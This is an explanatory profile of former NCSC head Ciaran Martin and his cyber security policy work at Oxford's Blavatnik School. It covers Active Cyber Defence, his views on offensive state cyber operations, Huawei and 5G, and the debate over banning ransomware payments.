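# Ciaran Martin's work on cyber security policy at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government

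## From the National Cyber Security Centre to Oxford

Ciaran Martin is a former British civil servant who founded the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK public body that advises on cyber security and helps manage serious incidents. He ran it until 31 August 2020. The next day he became a professor at the Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford University's school of public policy. Since then he has argued publicly about state hacking, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, whether ransomware victims should be free to pay, and most recently AI.

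Martin wrote in his newsletter, *Ciaran’s Cybery Substack*, that he had no background in cyber security before he joined GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. He spent most of his 23 years in government working on finance, the constitution and security at the National Audit Office, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. *Professor Ciaran Martin*, his Hertford College biography, lists him as the Cabinet Office's director of security and intelligence from 2008 to 2011 and its constitution director from 2011 to 2014. In the first job he worked on legal claims by former Guantánamo Bay detainees, where much of the evidence was secret. In the second he helped negotiate the terms of the 2014 Scottish independence referendum.

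GCHQ appointed Martin to its board as head of cyber security in December 2013, according to WiredGov's *NCSC announces Lindy Cameron as new CEO*. He recommended a national centre, and the government announced one in November 2015. Martin became its first chief executive in early 2016, and the centre opened that October. His biographies credit him with winning the argument for the centre. Many people also credit Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director.

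### What was new about the centre

Before 2016, a company with a cyber security problem had to deal with several public bodies. Martin listed the ones that the NCSC brought together in *Making the UK the safest place to live and do business online*: GCHQ's information security arm, the national computer emergency response team, a cyber assessment centre, and the cyber staff of the agency that advised on protecting infrastructure. The NCSC manages serious incidents, works on the security of critical national infrastructure (services a country cannot do without, such as power, water and health care), and gives advice and practical help to everyone else. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), it handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 of them as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before.

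In Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025), Martin described the change the centre had made as a move "from secret to open, and passive to active". GCHQ had had a security mission since 1919, but it had protected the secrets of the military and the intelligence services. Martin argued that nobody can protect a whole economy from behind barbed wire, because the people who need the advice are outside the fence. The centre still stayed part of GCHQ because, he said, its advice would count only if it was backed by GCHQ's data and expertise. He admitted that an organisation from the secret world was not always comfortable working in public.

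The "active" half was the bigger break in policy. The UK's 2011 strategy had relied on the market to produce secure behaviour. Its successor, reprinted by OODA Loop, concluded that this "has not achieved the scale and pace of change required". The government now intended to "intervene more actively" while still supporting market forces, according to the strategy's text in the UNODC's *Strategies Database*. In 2018, Madeline Carr, a scholar of cyber security at University College London, traced the shift to three market failures: continuing data breaches, too little private investment in security, and a lasting shortage of digital skills.

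Martin (2016) made his own version of the argument in *Billington Cyber Security Summit*, a speech he gave in Washington three weeks before the centre opened. He said that the great majority of attacks were "not terribly sophisticated" and that far too many of them still worked. His example was an attack on a British telecoms company. Early speculation had blamed a highly sophisticated attacker, but the method now looked like SQL injection, a 1990s technique in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. Some 65 per cent of large UK companies had reported a breach in the previous year. If the defences are old and well known but attacks still get through, the problem is something other than a lack of technology. Martin concluded that the market was "not quite working yet" and that government could legitimately take the lead, "at least temporarily".

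### Active Cyber Defence and its figures

The Active Cyber Defence programme put this into practice with largely automated services against common, low-grade attacks. Martin complained that earlier policy relied on every user doing the right thing, whereas these services mostly work without users having to do anything.

One example is spoofed email, since a sender can write a false address on an email about as easily as on an envelope. A standard called DMARC lets the owner of an internet domain, such as gov.uk, publish a rule for messages that claim to come from it. The receiving mail system checks whether the message came from an approved server or carries a valid digital signature. If the message fails, the system follows the owner's rule, which may be to quarantine or reject it. In the first trial, the failed messages went to the NCSC instead of to the public. Martin reported that someone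 had been sending 58,000 malicious emails a day from taxrefund@gov.uk, and that this stopped after the trial began.

The takedown service deals with phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money. A contractor, Netcraft, searches for the fake sites and asks their hosts to remove them. The service took down 217,173 web addresses in 2019, up from 192,256 in 2018, according to *Active Cyber Defence*, the NCSC's report on the programme's work in 2019. About 65 per cent of the campaigns behind the 2019 addresses were down within 24 hours.

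The speed gains in this record look real, though most came early. Martin told the Washington audience that the typical life of a phishing site imitating the UK government had fallen from 49 hours to 5. CIPP's *HMRC most targeted government body for cyber attacks*, a payroll institute's summary of the first full year, reports a fall from 42 hours to 10. The median was about 13 hours by 2018 and about 15 in 2019.

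The programme's best-known figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The UK's share of the world's phishing sites fell from 5.3 per cent in June 2016 to about 2 per cent at the end of 2018, but the NCSC itself explained that the number of campaigns hosted in the UK had stayed roughly flat, and that the share kept dropping because phishing grew elsewhere. Holding the number flat while the rest of the world's rose might still be an achievement, but it is hard to tell without a comparison country. The NCSC also acknowledged that a rise in blocked attacks can mean better blocking or more attacks, and that a fall can mean the criminals have gone somewhere else.

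The UK tax authority, HMRC, dropped out of the world's twenty most-imitated brands, and the NCSC gave most of the credit to anti-spoofing controls and constant takedowns. Over the same period, some criminals probably switched to imitating TV Licensing, which collects the fee that funds the BBC. In 2019 it was the target of more phishing campaigns than HMRC (1,313 against 1,277). Adoption of the anti-spoofing controls was also slow. Of the 7,059 mostly public sector domains that the NCSC monitored at the end of 2019, only 18 per cent had a DMARC rule strict enough to stop false messages, up from 10 per cent a year earlier.

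The services have kept growing since Martin left. HSToday's *Cyberattacks increase over 50% in past year, UK security agency says* reported from the centre's 2025 annual review that it had removed 1.2 million phishing campaigns, half of them within an hour. The government has also followed through on providing services only temporarily. In 2024 Whitehouse and Ellison, two of the centre's directors, announced in *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* that it would provide only what the market could not, and would try to hand over most successful new services within three years. On that principle, the centre planned to close Mail Check, its free tool for monitoring email security, and the sister service Web Check on 31 March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025).

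### The Oxford post

Martin's full title is Professor of Practice in the Management of Public Organisations. He explains that a professor of practice is someone the university asks to teach and research from practical experience, rather than a career academic. When the Blavatnik School of Government (2020) announced the appointment, its dean, Ngaire Woods, said that Martin would lead the School's work on cyber security.

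The fullest description of the job is in *Business Appointment Application* (2020), from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted posts that senior officials took after leaving government. Martin undertook to develop a strand on technology and public policy for the Master of Public Policy degree and a practical course on what leaders need to know about cyber security. Most of the students would come from outside Britain.

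According to an undated profile by the Blavatnik School of Government, Martin created a cyber security module for the master's degree and an online course for public sector leaders, ran workshops on press conferences and handling crises, and worked with researchers on national cyber strategy for countries with few resources. He was also due to become co-director of the degree in the 2022–23 academic year. Hertford College, where he is a senior research fellow, now also lists technology policy and public administration among his subjects. He co-directs the Aig-Imoukhuede Public Leaders Programme in Nigeria, and his first book, an overview of cyber security, is due in 2027. The public record of his teaching is mostly course titles and short descriptions, so his speeches, interviews and essays are a better guide to what he thinks.

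In the School's profile, Martin recalled visiting as a guest speaker while he still ran the NCSC. He was used to being accused of being soft on China, but some of the students argued for the Chinese view of the internet, and he found their questions harder.

### Work outside the university

Martin also holds paid and unpaid roles elsewhere, several of them with firms that make money from cyber security. ACOBA's *Martin, Ciaran* gives the dates up to early 2022. SANS Institute's *Ciaran Martin* and Computer Weekly's *Cyber non-profit enlists ex-NCSC head as technical chair* cover later appointments.

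| Organisation | What it is | Martin's role | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paladin Capital Group | US venture capital firm investing in cyber security | Managing director and strategic adviser | September 2020 |
| Garrison | UK security technology company | Adviser | September 2020 |
| Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) | Defence and security think tank | Distinguished fellow | October 2020 (clearance) |
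| McKinsey | Management consultancy | Adviser | October 2020 (clearance) |
| CyberCX | Australian cyber security consultancy | Adviser, later UK chair | September 2021 |
| Red Sift | Email security company | Adviser | October 2021 |
| Palo Alto Networks | US cyber security company | Public sector advisory board member | December 2021 |
| Cylon Ventures | Investor in cyber security start-ups | Advisory board member | January 2022 |
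| SANS Institute | Cyber security training company | Director of its Cyber Leaders Network, now also non-executive director | January 2023 |
| Cyber Monitoring Centre | Non-profit that grades cyber incidents by severity | Chair of technical committee | January 2024 |

Some of these roles have probably lapsed. Texas Law's *Ciaran Martin*, among the most recent biographies, lists Paladin, CyberCX, SANS and Red Sift but not Garrison, McKinsey or Palo Alto Networks. It adds a visiting professorship at the University of Texas and a trusteeship of Our Future Health, a medical research charity. Sources also differ on his role at Paladin. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2020) describes an advisory board seat with two meetings a year, advice on investment strategy and work with the firm's companies. Paladin Capital Group's *Cyber VC Paladin appoints former NCSC CEO Ciaran Martin as MD*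 (2020) announced him that September as a managing director.

The committee barred him from using privileged information, and for two years from lobbying the UK government for these firms or advising them on its contracts. It saw little risk that any post was a reward for past decisions. It was slightly more concerned about CyberCX, which wanted to expand in the UK. In ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2021), the committee noted that his contacts in the UK security sector could give the company an unfair advantage. It therefore also banned him for two years from using those contacts to win business and from advising the company on policies he had been responsible for. The two-year limits ended in August 2022, but the ban on using privileged information has no end date.

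The retirement of Mail Check provides a concrete example of Martin's commercial interest. In February 2026 he appeared in a webinar with Rahul Powar, the head of Red Sift, which sells a replacement. Powar (2026), in *Active Cyber Defence*, quotes him asking, "Who owns our email authentication now that the NCSC doesn't?" The question is fair, but Martin was advising Red Sift when he asked it. His belief in government intervention is older than any of these jobs, as he argued for it in 2016 as a civil servant. His commercial interest is a reason to check his claims about what companies and governments should buy, but much less of a reason to doubt him when he accuses the industry of exaggerating.

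### What he takes for granted

Three beliefs recur in nearly everything Martin has written since 2020. One is that many of the problems in cyber security are "economic and social, not technical", as he put it in *Ciaran's Crispy Cogitations* when introducing a December 2022 essay on data breaches at two Australian companies. Discussing the 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer, he told Computer Weekly that a well-run company had not suddenly become stupid or negligent, and that people should look at the priorities the law had set for it. For years, he said, UK law had been very onerous on protecting personal data but very light on keeping services running. A company that follows those incentives will guard its customer records and underinvest in recovering from a shutdown.

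This explains well why known defences go unused, but it explains less where no good defence exists or where replacing old equipment is a hard engineering problem. In 2016 Martin himself called the difficulty of securing old "legacy" systems a common thread in major incidents across allied countries. He would presumably reply that deciding to pay for replacements is still an economic decision.

Martin believes the state should act where markets fail. Free public services may crowd out commercial ones and leave users without a replacement when the government withdraws, much as happened to users of Mail Check, a free email checker, in 2026. Martin's answer in 2016 was to keep the state's role temporary and let private companies lead any measure that reached beyond government. More recently he has put more weight on law, which can impose duties that, unlike a service such as Mail Check, have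 no natural end date. TechInformed's *Ciaran Martin on what's next for cyber leadership* reports that he called for stronger legislation and more government intervention.

The remaining belief concerns FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt), a pejorative name for exaggerated warnings used to sell security products. Martin devoted a January 2025 episode of his SANS Institute podcast to it. The examples include a story about killer drones that ended in a retraction, and a warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" from former US defence secretary Leon Panetta. The episode also covers a speech in which Ian Levy, Martin's technical director at the NCSC, accused security companies of selling the public magic amulets and medieval witchcraft. It discusses these alongside attacks that did serious damage, such as the one on the Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline, and an accidental failure of UK air traffic control.

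Martin concedes to Computer Weekly that exaggerating cyber risk gets the attention of big companies, but he objects that it was also "accidentally a bit infantilising". People in the Cold War feared nuclear war and knew that they could do nothing about it. A company that hears about cyber risk in the same terms may decide that cyber security is the government's job and neglect the basic work that would have stopped most attacks. This is plausible, but he argues from experience and offers no data on how companies respond to frightening warnings.

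Not every alarming forecast is FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt). In a 2016 speech, Martin took care not to overstate the terrorist threat, saying that the main groups had the intent to launch a destructive cyber attack but not the capability. But he also predicted that Britain would suffer a cyber attack grave enough to become a national crisis. "I expect – frankly I know – that we will face one," he said. Eight months later, North Korea's WannaCry malware spread into the National Health Service and disrupted hospitals across England.

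## State cyber operations and Huawei

North Korean hackers created WannaCry, but it spread using a tool that came from the US signals intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which had lost control of it. Martin uses the case to argue for restraint in offensive cyber operations, in which a state breaks into or disrupts someone else's computer systems to gain an advantage. He made the argument most fully in a lecture at King's College London, *Cyber-weapons are called viruses for a reason*, in November 2020, ten weeks after leaving the NCSC.

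### The 2020 lecture

The government was then conducting a defence review that looked likely to expand the UK's cyber capabilities. Martin recalled a senior figure in government asking him, early in his time at the NCSC, "Where's the red button?" He thought officials understood the subject better by 2020 but still talked about it loosely, partly because they used the same words for very different operations. According to BBC News' *'Don't weaponise the net' warns former NCSC cyber-chief Ciaran Martin*, he sorted these operations into five levels of rising seriousness, with the initials HACKS.

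| Level | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Breaks into an opponent's systems to stop them acting | Keeping a terrorist group from publishing propaganda |
| Adversarial infrastructure destruction | Disables the systems an opponent uses for its own operations | US action against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian online influence operation |
| Counter-influencing | Promotes information, or plants cyber weapons for later use | Chinese implants in US infrastructure |
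| Kinetic attack | Disrupts a physical target | The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid |
| Systems-wide attack | Disrupts a whole society, which is effectively war | No known case |

Only the Internet Research Agency example is Martin's own; the others apply his definitions. He drew his main line between infrastructure destruction and counter-influencing. He admitted that the order is rough, since destroying an opponent's servers can be more aggressive than looking around inside its energy network. But he worried that Western governments would drift up the scale "without really understanding what's at stake".

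One of Martin's arguments is that cyber operations can spread beyond their targets. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked Ukrainian organisations with the NotPetya malware, which spread outside Ukraine and did about $10 billion of commercial damage. It badly disrupted the shipping company Maersk and also disrupted a Cadbury chocolate factory in Tasmania. Martin asked his audience how they would feel if a Western operation did the same to companies across Asia.

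Tools can also leak without anyone launching an operation, as happened with WannaCry. The NSA had found a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files. It wrote a tool called EternalBlue to exploit the flaw and kept both secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. A month later, North Korean hackers combined it with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data so that its users can demand money. This produced a worm, a program that copies itself across networks without human help. It hit more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to Gresham College (2025). The NCSC declared a major national incident at once because hospitals were in trouble, although it was not sure for a long time who was responsible.

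Martin concluded that it is irresponsible for a government to assume its tools will never leak. WannaCry supports him, but the leak alone did not cause the damage. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months before the attack, so better maintenance would have protected most of the victims, which fits Martin's preference for defence. A bigger problem for his argument is that the NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue to collect intelligence, and Martin has no objection to Western espionage. A government that gave up every operation above his line could still hoard vulnerabilities for spying, and those could still leak.

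Martin also argues that Western countries have more to lose in a cyber contest, because their hospitals, shops and local councils run on the same insecure technology that their intelligence agencies exploit abroad. An adversary can now harass a civilian population on a large scale without going near its territory. Martin thinks such a contest takes place "on adversary turf", and that open societies gain more from making the technology safer for everyone. He said the UK could perhaps look again at its other capabilities if it became considerably better protected at every level.

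### The case for offensive operations

American strategists argue that a country cannot choose to stay out of this contest. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, introduced a doctrine called persistent engagement in 2018. Its theorists Harknett, Fischerkeller and Goldman explain the reasoning in *U.K. National Cyber Force, Responsible Cyber Power, and Cyber Persistence Theory* (2023). They argue that networks connect all states all the time, and that each state has flaws the others can exploit. Small intrusions never stop, so threatening to punish attacks does little good. A state becomes secure by finding its own flaws before others use them and by continuously exploiting its opponents' flaws. If it holds back, it will lose power to states that do not. The related US strategy, "defend forward", involves going after attackers in their own networks.

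The UK's version comes from the National Cyber Force, which the government set up in 2020 with staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and the Secret Intelligence Service. Its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) starts from the position that Britain cannot leave adversaries to operate online "with impunity". Cyber operations can reach people anywhere without anyone being there in person, and they are sometimes the only practical way to disrupt an adversary's online activity. The force often prefers to make a system unreliable over a long period, since an opponent can quickly replace one that has stopped working altogether. A criminal gang or hostile agency that no longer trusts its data may plan badly long after the fault has gone. The force calls this the "doctrine of cognitive effect".

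Harknett and his co-authors see the British document as confirmation of their theory, because they think the two countries reached the same conclusions independently. The claim of independence is hard to accept, since they also write that the British approach draws on the experience of the force's partners, and Goldman led the team that wrote Cyber Command's 2018 vision statement.

Martin worries about tools escaping, but the force says it designs its capabilities to be predictable and controllable, and that it weighs the risks at several stages of approval before an operation goes ahead. These safeguards address the recklessness behind NotPetya well, but they are much weaker against a case like WannaCry, which began when somebody else got hold of the tool. The force also prefers to build "blocks of capability" that it can reuse against many targets. This is efficient, but a reusable tool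 is presumably more useful to a thief than one built for a single network.

### Do these operations reduce attacks?

Martin and the National Cyber Force disagree less than their language suggests. The force puts resilience "at the heart" of the UK's defence, and most of the operations it describes would fall on Martin's first two levels. Martin told a questioner in 2020 that much of defend forward was aggressive action on his second level, and "less far up the scale than one might think". Their disagreement is over whether running such operations every day leaves a country with fewer attacks to deal with or adds to the general insecurity that makes attacks easy.

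The evidence that state cyber operations reduce attacks is weak. The National Cyber Force reports that its recent work against sophisticated hacking groups has constrained them for longer than earlier operations did, but it gives no names or figures. It accepts that measuring the effect of covert work is "often very hard", and that there is limited evidence that cyber operations are a main contributor to deterrence. In RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, academics interpret the force as rejecting deterrence by punishment but implicitly relying on deterrence by denial, which means making attacks too difficult to be worthwhile.

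The best public example comes from the police. In 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency took over the systems of the ransomware group LockBit and used the group's own website to embarrass it. A chapter in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), which Harknett wrote with a co-author, treats this as a model of how technical disruption and distrust can work together. The National Cyber Force paid for the book, but its editors acknowledge that researchers have almost no primary evidence on operations by the force or other UK bodies. Some contributors have the opposite worry to Martin's, that Britain's commitment to responsible behaviour will hold it back in wartime.

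The harms that support Martin's argument are public and large, but few, and Russia was to blame for the most expensive. The record does not settle the matter, but it gives him a strong case against stockpiling tools that would be dangerous in other hands, and a weaker one against narrow operations to disable an attacker's servers. A proper test would compare attacks on similar targets before and after a campaign and check whether the attackers had moved elsewhere. The force could do this better than anyone outside it.

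### What Martin took from Ukraine

A week into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Martin wrote in *Cyber Realism in a Time of War* (2022) that he expected cyber operations to affect the war "at the margins". Even sceptics like him, he wrote, had been surprised by how little Russia had used its hackers. He sided with the MP Tobias Ellwood, who had told Boris Johnson, then prime minister, three months before the invasion, "You can't hold ground in cyber." Ellwood was replying to Johnson's claim that the days of big tank battles in Europe were over and that cyber was among the things to invest in.

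He gave four reasons why such operations disappoint the people who order them.

- **Ease.** Knocking a website offline is simple. To attack a power grid, hackers have to get into the network, stay hidden, find the right part and tailor the code to it. A leader cannot order this one day and expect results the next.
- **Effectiveness.** The easier operations embarrass a government like Russia's but are unlikely to change its mind.
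- **Escalation.** Everyone would know who was behind an unusually sophisticated attack on a British or American power grid, so a decisive secret blow is a fantasy.
- **Ethics.** A Western government would have to ask whether it was willing to disrupt Russian hospitals.

Martin gave the example of an anonymous US official who had told NBC News that America could do anything from slowing Russian trains to making them "fall off the track". He answered that sabotaging the signals should make trains stop, and that no sensible railway has a computer that a hacker can reprogram to derail them.

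Later research largely supports his forecast about the battlefield. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, found that the operations had apparently had little military impact, probably for many reasons, including Russian weaknesses, Ukrainian defences and the nature of cyberspace. *Cyber War and Ukraine*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes this mainly to the defences.

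Martin's policy depends on which explanation is right. If cyber weapons are simply poor weapons, Western governments have little reason to buy more of them, but also less reason to fear them. If Ukraine's defenders beat a capable attacker, governments should invest in defence. Martin leaned towards the first explanation in 2022, but by June 2023 he was giving the defenders much more credit. In a speech in Wellington, which the consultancy CyberCX published as *Ciaran Martin addresses the Victoria University Centre for Strategic Studies* (2023), he quoted Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, as saying that "the defender always has a vote." He acknowledged that Russia had shown the power of a coordinated attack at the start of the invasion, when it knocked out the Viasat satellite network that Ukrainian commanders used. After that, he argued, Ukraine held out with help from allied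 governments and technology companies. Within days it had moved its government systems from its own ageing machines to American cloud services, so Russia now had to attack systems run by Microsoft and Amazon.

The two explanations can both be partly true, and together they make Martin's view of cyber weapons more coherent than it first appears. He thinks these weapons are bad at achieving what their users want and quite good at causing damage nobody intended. His best evidence is NotPetya, which, as he pointed out, would have done far less damage worldwide if the hackers had done their job better.

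### China's change of purpose

By 2025 Martin was more worried about China. In *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, published that March, he called the transformation of China's capabilities the biggest change in the threat to the West in more than a decade. He wrote that Russia's hackers had underperformed as badly in Ukraine as its army had in the assault on Kyiv, and had made no serious attempt to deter Western countries from helping. Criminals based in Russia had caused the serious disruption of Western infrastructure in the 2020s.

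Chinese hackers used to steal mostly company secrets. Martin attributes the change in their aims partly to Xi Jinping's centralisation of the state and partly to Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor whose 2013 leaks showed Beijing the extent of American surveillance. Two operations that reflected this change came to light in 2023 and 2024. In Salt Typhoon, Chinese intelligence broke into US telecoms networks to spy on a vast scale. In Volt Typhoon, a Chinese military unit hid implants in American utilities, transport and other services, apparently for use in a confrontation over Taiwan. To illustrate the threat, Martin asked readers to imagine dozens or hundreds of simultaneous ransomware attacks, with no option of paying a ransom to end them.

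American officials of both parties wanted to respond in kind. War on the Rocks quotes Mike Waltz, then the incoming national security adviser, describing the implants as "cyber time bombs" and calling for the US to impose consequences on China. Martin thought retaliating for Salt Typhoon made no sense, because America presumably spies on China in much the same way. Volt Typhoon had not yet disrupted anything, so there was nothing to retaliate for. He wanted Washington to warn Beijing of severe consequences if it ever set off the implants, but he thought it more important to detect intruders, replace old equipment and learn to cope when a major network fails.

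He also wrote that Western offensive capabilities should be "primed to engage properly should the need arise", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier work. He said in 2022 that an attack on infrastructure takes a long time to prepare. To be ready to launch one, a Western agency would probably have to get into Chinese networks in advance, and planting weapons for later use goes beyond the limit he set in 2020. One way to resolve this would be to threaten something other than a cyber attack. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a 2025 paper that cites Martin, argues that deterrence has to draw on every kind of state power.

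Official warnings in 2026 support his concern about China and about insecure technology in general. In April the NCSC warned that most hackers linked to China were using covert networks, made up mainly of hijacked home and small-office routers and smart devices. Volt Typhoon has used such networks to plant its implants, so a cheap router in a British home can help an attack on a power company abroad. In June the centre reported more than 200 incidents in a year affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations around it, and linked about 75 per cent to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. That is a larger role for states than Martin's 2025 account might suggest. But the total does not separate spying from disruption, so he may still be right that criminals do most of the disrupting.

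### Huawei and the edge of the network

While he ran the NCSC, Martin had to give official advice on a different Chinese risk, buying Huawei equipment for Britain's 5G mobile networks. The dispute with Australia and the United States concerned the design of those networks. Masts and base stations at the edge exchange radio signals with phones. Systems at the core check who a subscriber is, direct calls and data, and connect the network to the rest of the world. Whoever controls the core could see or disrupt everything on the network, while a compromised mast affects only the area around it.

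The core of older networks sat in a few well-guarded buildings, but much of the 5G core is software that can run on ordinary servers, and operators can move some of it close to the masts to cut delays. Technology Decisions' *Huawei cleared to provide equipment for UK 5G* summarises the Australian and American conclusion that the distinction between core and edge was no longer meaningful enough. On this view, banning Huawei from the core alone would protect less and less as the network developed. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, accepted that the line was less clear than before. His answer was to define the sensitive functions by what they do and keep Huawei out of them, wherever in the network they run.

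In January 2020 the UK government followed the NCSC's approach and classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor, meaning a supplier whose equipment it restricts on security grounds. It excluded such vendors from the core of 5G and full-fibre networks and capped their share of the rest at 35 per cent. The cap was a compromise between the dangers of relying on Huawei and of having too few suppliers, since Nokia and Ericsson were the only other large ones in Europe. The policy did not assume that Huawei was trustworthy. The NCSC (2020) advised operators to use a high-risk vendor only under a plan that the NCSC had designed and would oversee, and Huawei was the only company with such a plan.

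Michael Shoebridge, an Australian defence analyst, criticised the UK's position after Martin spoke in Brussels. In *Why is the UK Jeopardizing its Five Eyes Partnership over 5G?* (2019), he argued that Britain was sticking to a choice from a decade earlier although both the technology and China's place in the world had changed.

Levy's answer is technically sound if operators maintain the boundary through years of software updates. It deals less well with a crisis in which Beijing orders Huawei to stop supporting its equipment or to sabotage it. The 35 per cent cap would limit the damage, but losing a third of a country's masts would still be serious. Deciding how much of that risk to accept requires a political judgement about China, on which British and Australian ministers could reasonably differ even if their engineers agreed.

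The policy lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States changed its export rules to stop chipmakers anywhere from using American technology to make Huawei's chips without a licence, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around different components. The NCSC concluded that this had increased the risk to UK networks, because its own plan depended on British specialists being able to examine and understand the equipment. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, announced that Huawei would have no part in future 5G networks and that operators must remove its existing equipment from them by 2027.

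RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* attributes the reversal mainly to the effect of sanctions on supply, and finds no fundamental rethink of the technical risk. In *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* (2020), a trade journalist found "a mixture of rigour and improvisation" in the reasoning. The reversal therefore exposes a weakness in the January policy, which relied on a supplier that Washington could cripple at any time, but it does not show that Australia was right about core and edge.

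The government made the removal legally binding in October 2022. It gave operators until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the network core, eleven months longer than it had first planned, and kept the 2027 deadline for 5G as a whole. As of December 2026, operators have about a year left to remove the rest.

### Chinese technology after he left office

Martin was still in charge of the NCSC at the time of both the January and the July advice, so neither necessarily reflects his personal opinion. According to a Blavatnik School listing, he told Politico soon after he left that neither Britain nor America was likely to change its position on Huawei. He did not call for the company's return.

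Martin seems to think the argument about Huawei crowded out a more important one. In the discussion after his 2020 lecture, he said that a more Western supply chain would be an opportunity if governments paid for security from the start, but could leave countries weaker if they repeated old mistakes. For existing technology, he advised thinking about where it came from, but also said to "just assume it's rubbish" and plan for its failure. Two months later, in *Oral evidence* (2021) to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, he said that the trustworthiness of a piece of equipment and of a whole supply chain were different problems. He wanted Britain and its allies to make the next generation of technology much safer than the last.

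Congress responded to the Salt Typhoon hack by funding a $3 billion programme to replace the remaining Chinese equipment in US networks. But the hack, Martin wrote, "had nothing to do with Chinese kit". The intruders had come in through old and vulnerable Western equipment. He praised Britain for imposing legal security duties on telecoms companies, but he credited a 2022 act on product security, when the main duties are in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021.

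The example shows that banning Huawei does not keep Chinese spies out, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the ban was wise. The largest American carriers had never relied on Huawei, so the hackers had little choice but to use Western equipment. The example also does not address the worry that Beijing could order a supplier to act in a crisis, without needing to find a flaw. Martin has an interest in the question, since the evidence he picks out makes his former organisation's advice look better.

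Martin has also written about digital sovereignty, which he treats as a country's ability to sustain its digital economy without depending on others. He thinks America largely has it, despite lacking a big maker of telecoms equipment, and that China is getting there, partly because US sanctions made it determined never to rely on foreign supplies again. The European Union often talks about sovereignty but has little technology of its own beyond Nokia and Ericsson, so its power comes mostly from regulation. Many poorer countries fear having to choose between America and China. Britain is also in a weak position, as it discovered in 2020 when an American export rule overturned its telecoms policy in two months.

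## Whether to ban ransomware payments

Martin blames criminals based in Russia, more than any government, for the serious disruption of Western infrastructure in the 2020s. Their main tool is ransomware, and British police can seldom arrest them. He therefore wants governments to cut off their money by making it illegal for victims to pay. He has asked for serious work on how a ban could function, though headlines tend to present this as a demand for an immediate ban.

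### How an attack makes money

Ransomware criminals usually start without a particular victim in mind. Jamie MacColl, a cyber researcher at RUSI, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in March 2025 that criminals scan the internet for vulnerabilities and buy stolen passwords, then exploit whatever they find. Many are "affiliates", who use another gang's software and share the proceeds with that gang. Once inside a network, they copy valuable data and encrypt the originals so that nobody can read them without a key.

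The attackers can now sell the victim the key. A victim with good backups doesn't need it, so gangs turned to "double extortion", which Behr, in *ABI Defends Against Claims Ransomware Pay-outs Fund Crime*, describes. They also threaten to publish what they copied, and backups are no help against that. The victim pays in cryptocurrency, which is easy to launder. The profit margin can reach 98 per cent, according to a figure from the ransom negotiators Coveware in SoS-VO's *To Pay or Not to Pay?*

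Paying a ransom does not reliably recover a victim's data or ensure that the gang deletes its copy. In a 2023 survey cited in Computer Weekly's *Banning ransomware payments back on the agenda*, only 34 per cent of British respondents got their data back after a single payment. Victims can test a decryption key, but they have no way to check that stolen data has been deleted.

The law firm Mallesons explains that a cyber insurance policy may reimburse all or part of a ransom, and that the victim may need the insurer's consent before paying. The insurer also supplies specialists to help with the recovery.

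### What Martin has asked for

Martin raised the idea within weeks of leaving the NCSC. Insurance Journal (2020) previewed a speech to RUSI in which he asked for "a serious examination" of whether to make it illegal for UK organisations to pay ransoms. He said the case for a ban was "not a slam dunk" and that, if the answer was no, the government should think of something else.

In January 2021 he criticised insurance cover for ransoms, telling the Guardian that "people are paying bitcoin to criminals and claiming back cash," as quoted in Global Reinsurance's *Insurers are inadvertently funding organised crime by covering ransom payments*. He wanted the government to seriously consider banning such payments, or at least to hold a major consultation with the industry. FStech's *UK insurers defend ransomware payment coverage* reports that he also said the problem was far broader than insurers.

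Newman (2021), chief innovation officer at the cyber insurer CFC, objected to Martin's argument in *The real fuel behind cyber crime*, writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that fewer than 15 per cent of businesses worldwide bought cyber insurance, and that in his experience insured firms were less inclined to pay because they had experts to guide them. He had a commercial interest, but later research supported him. RUSI's *Think Tank* (2023) summarises a study which found that insured victims were not much more likely to pay than uninsured ones. The finding does not settle whether insured victims pay larger sums, but it makes insurance a poor target. A ban on reimbursement would also leave most victims as free to pay as before.

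Two Australian data breaches in late 2022 gave Martin a better case. Hackers stole customer records from Optus, the country's second-largest telecoms company, and Medibank, its biggest health insurer, and demanded money not to publish them. Both attempts failed, according to SoS-VO's *Australia Is Considering a Ban on Cyber Ransom Payments*. The Optus hackers released a small part of the data and claimed to have deleted the rest, but the Medibank hackers published a great deal. The Medibank breach affected 9.7 million people, and HIPAA Journal reports that the company expected it to cost A$25 million to A$35 million before any fines or lawsuits. Medibank had no cyber insurance because it thought the price was too high.

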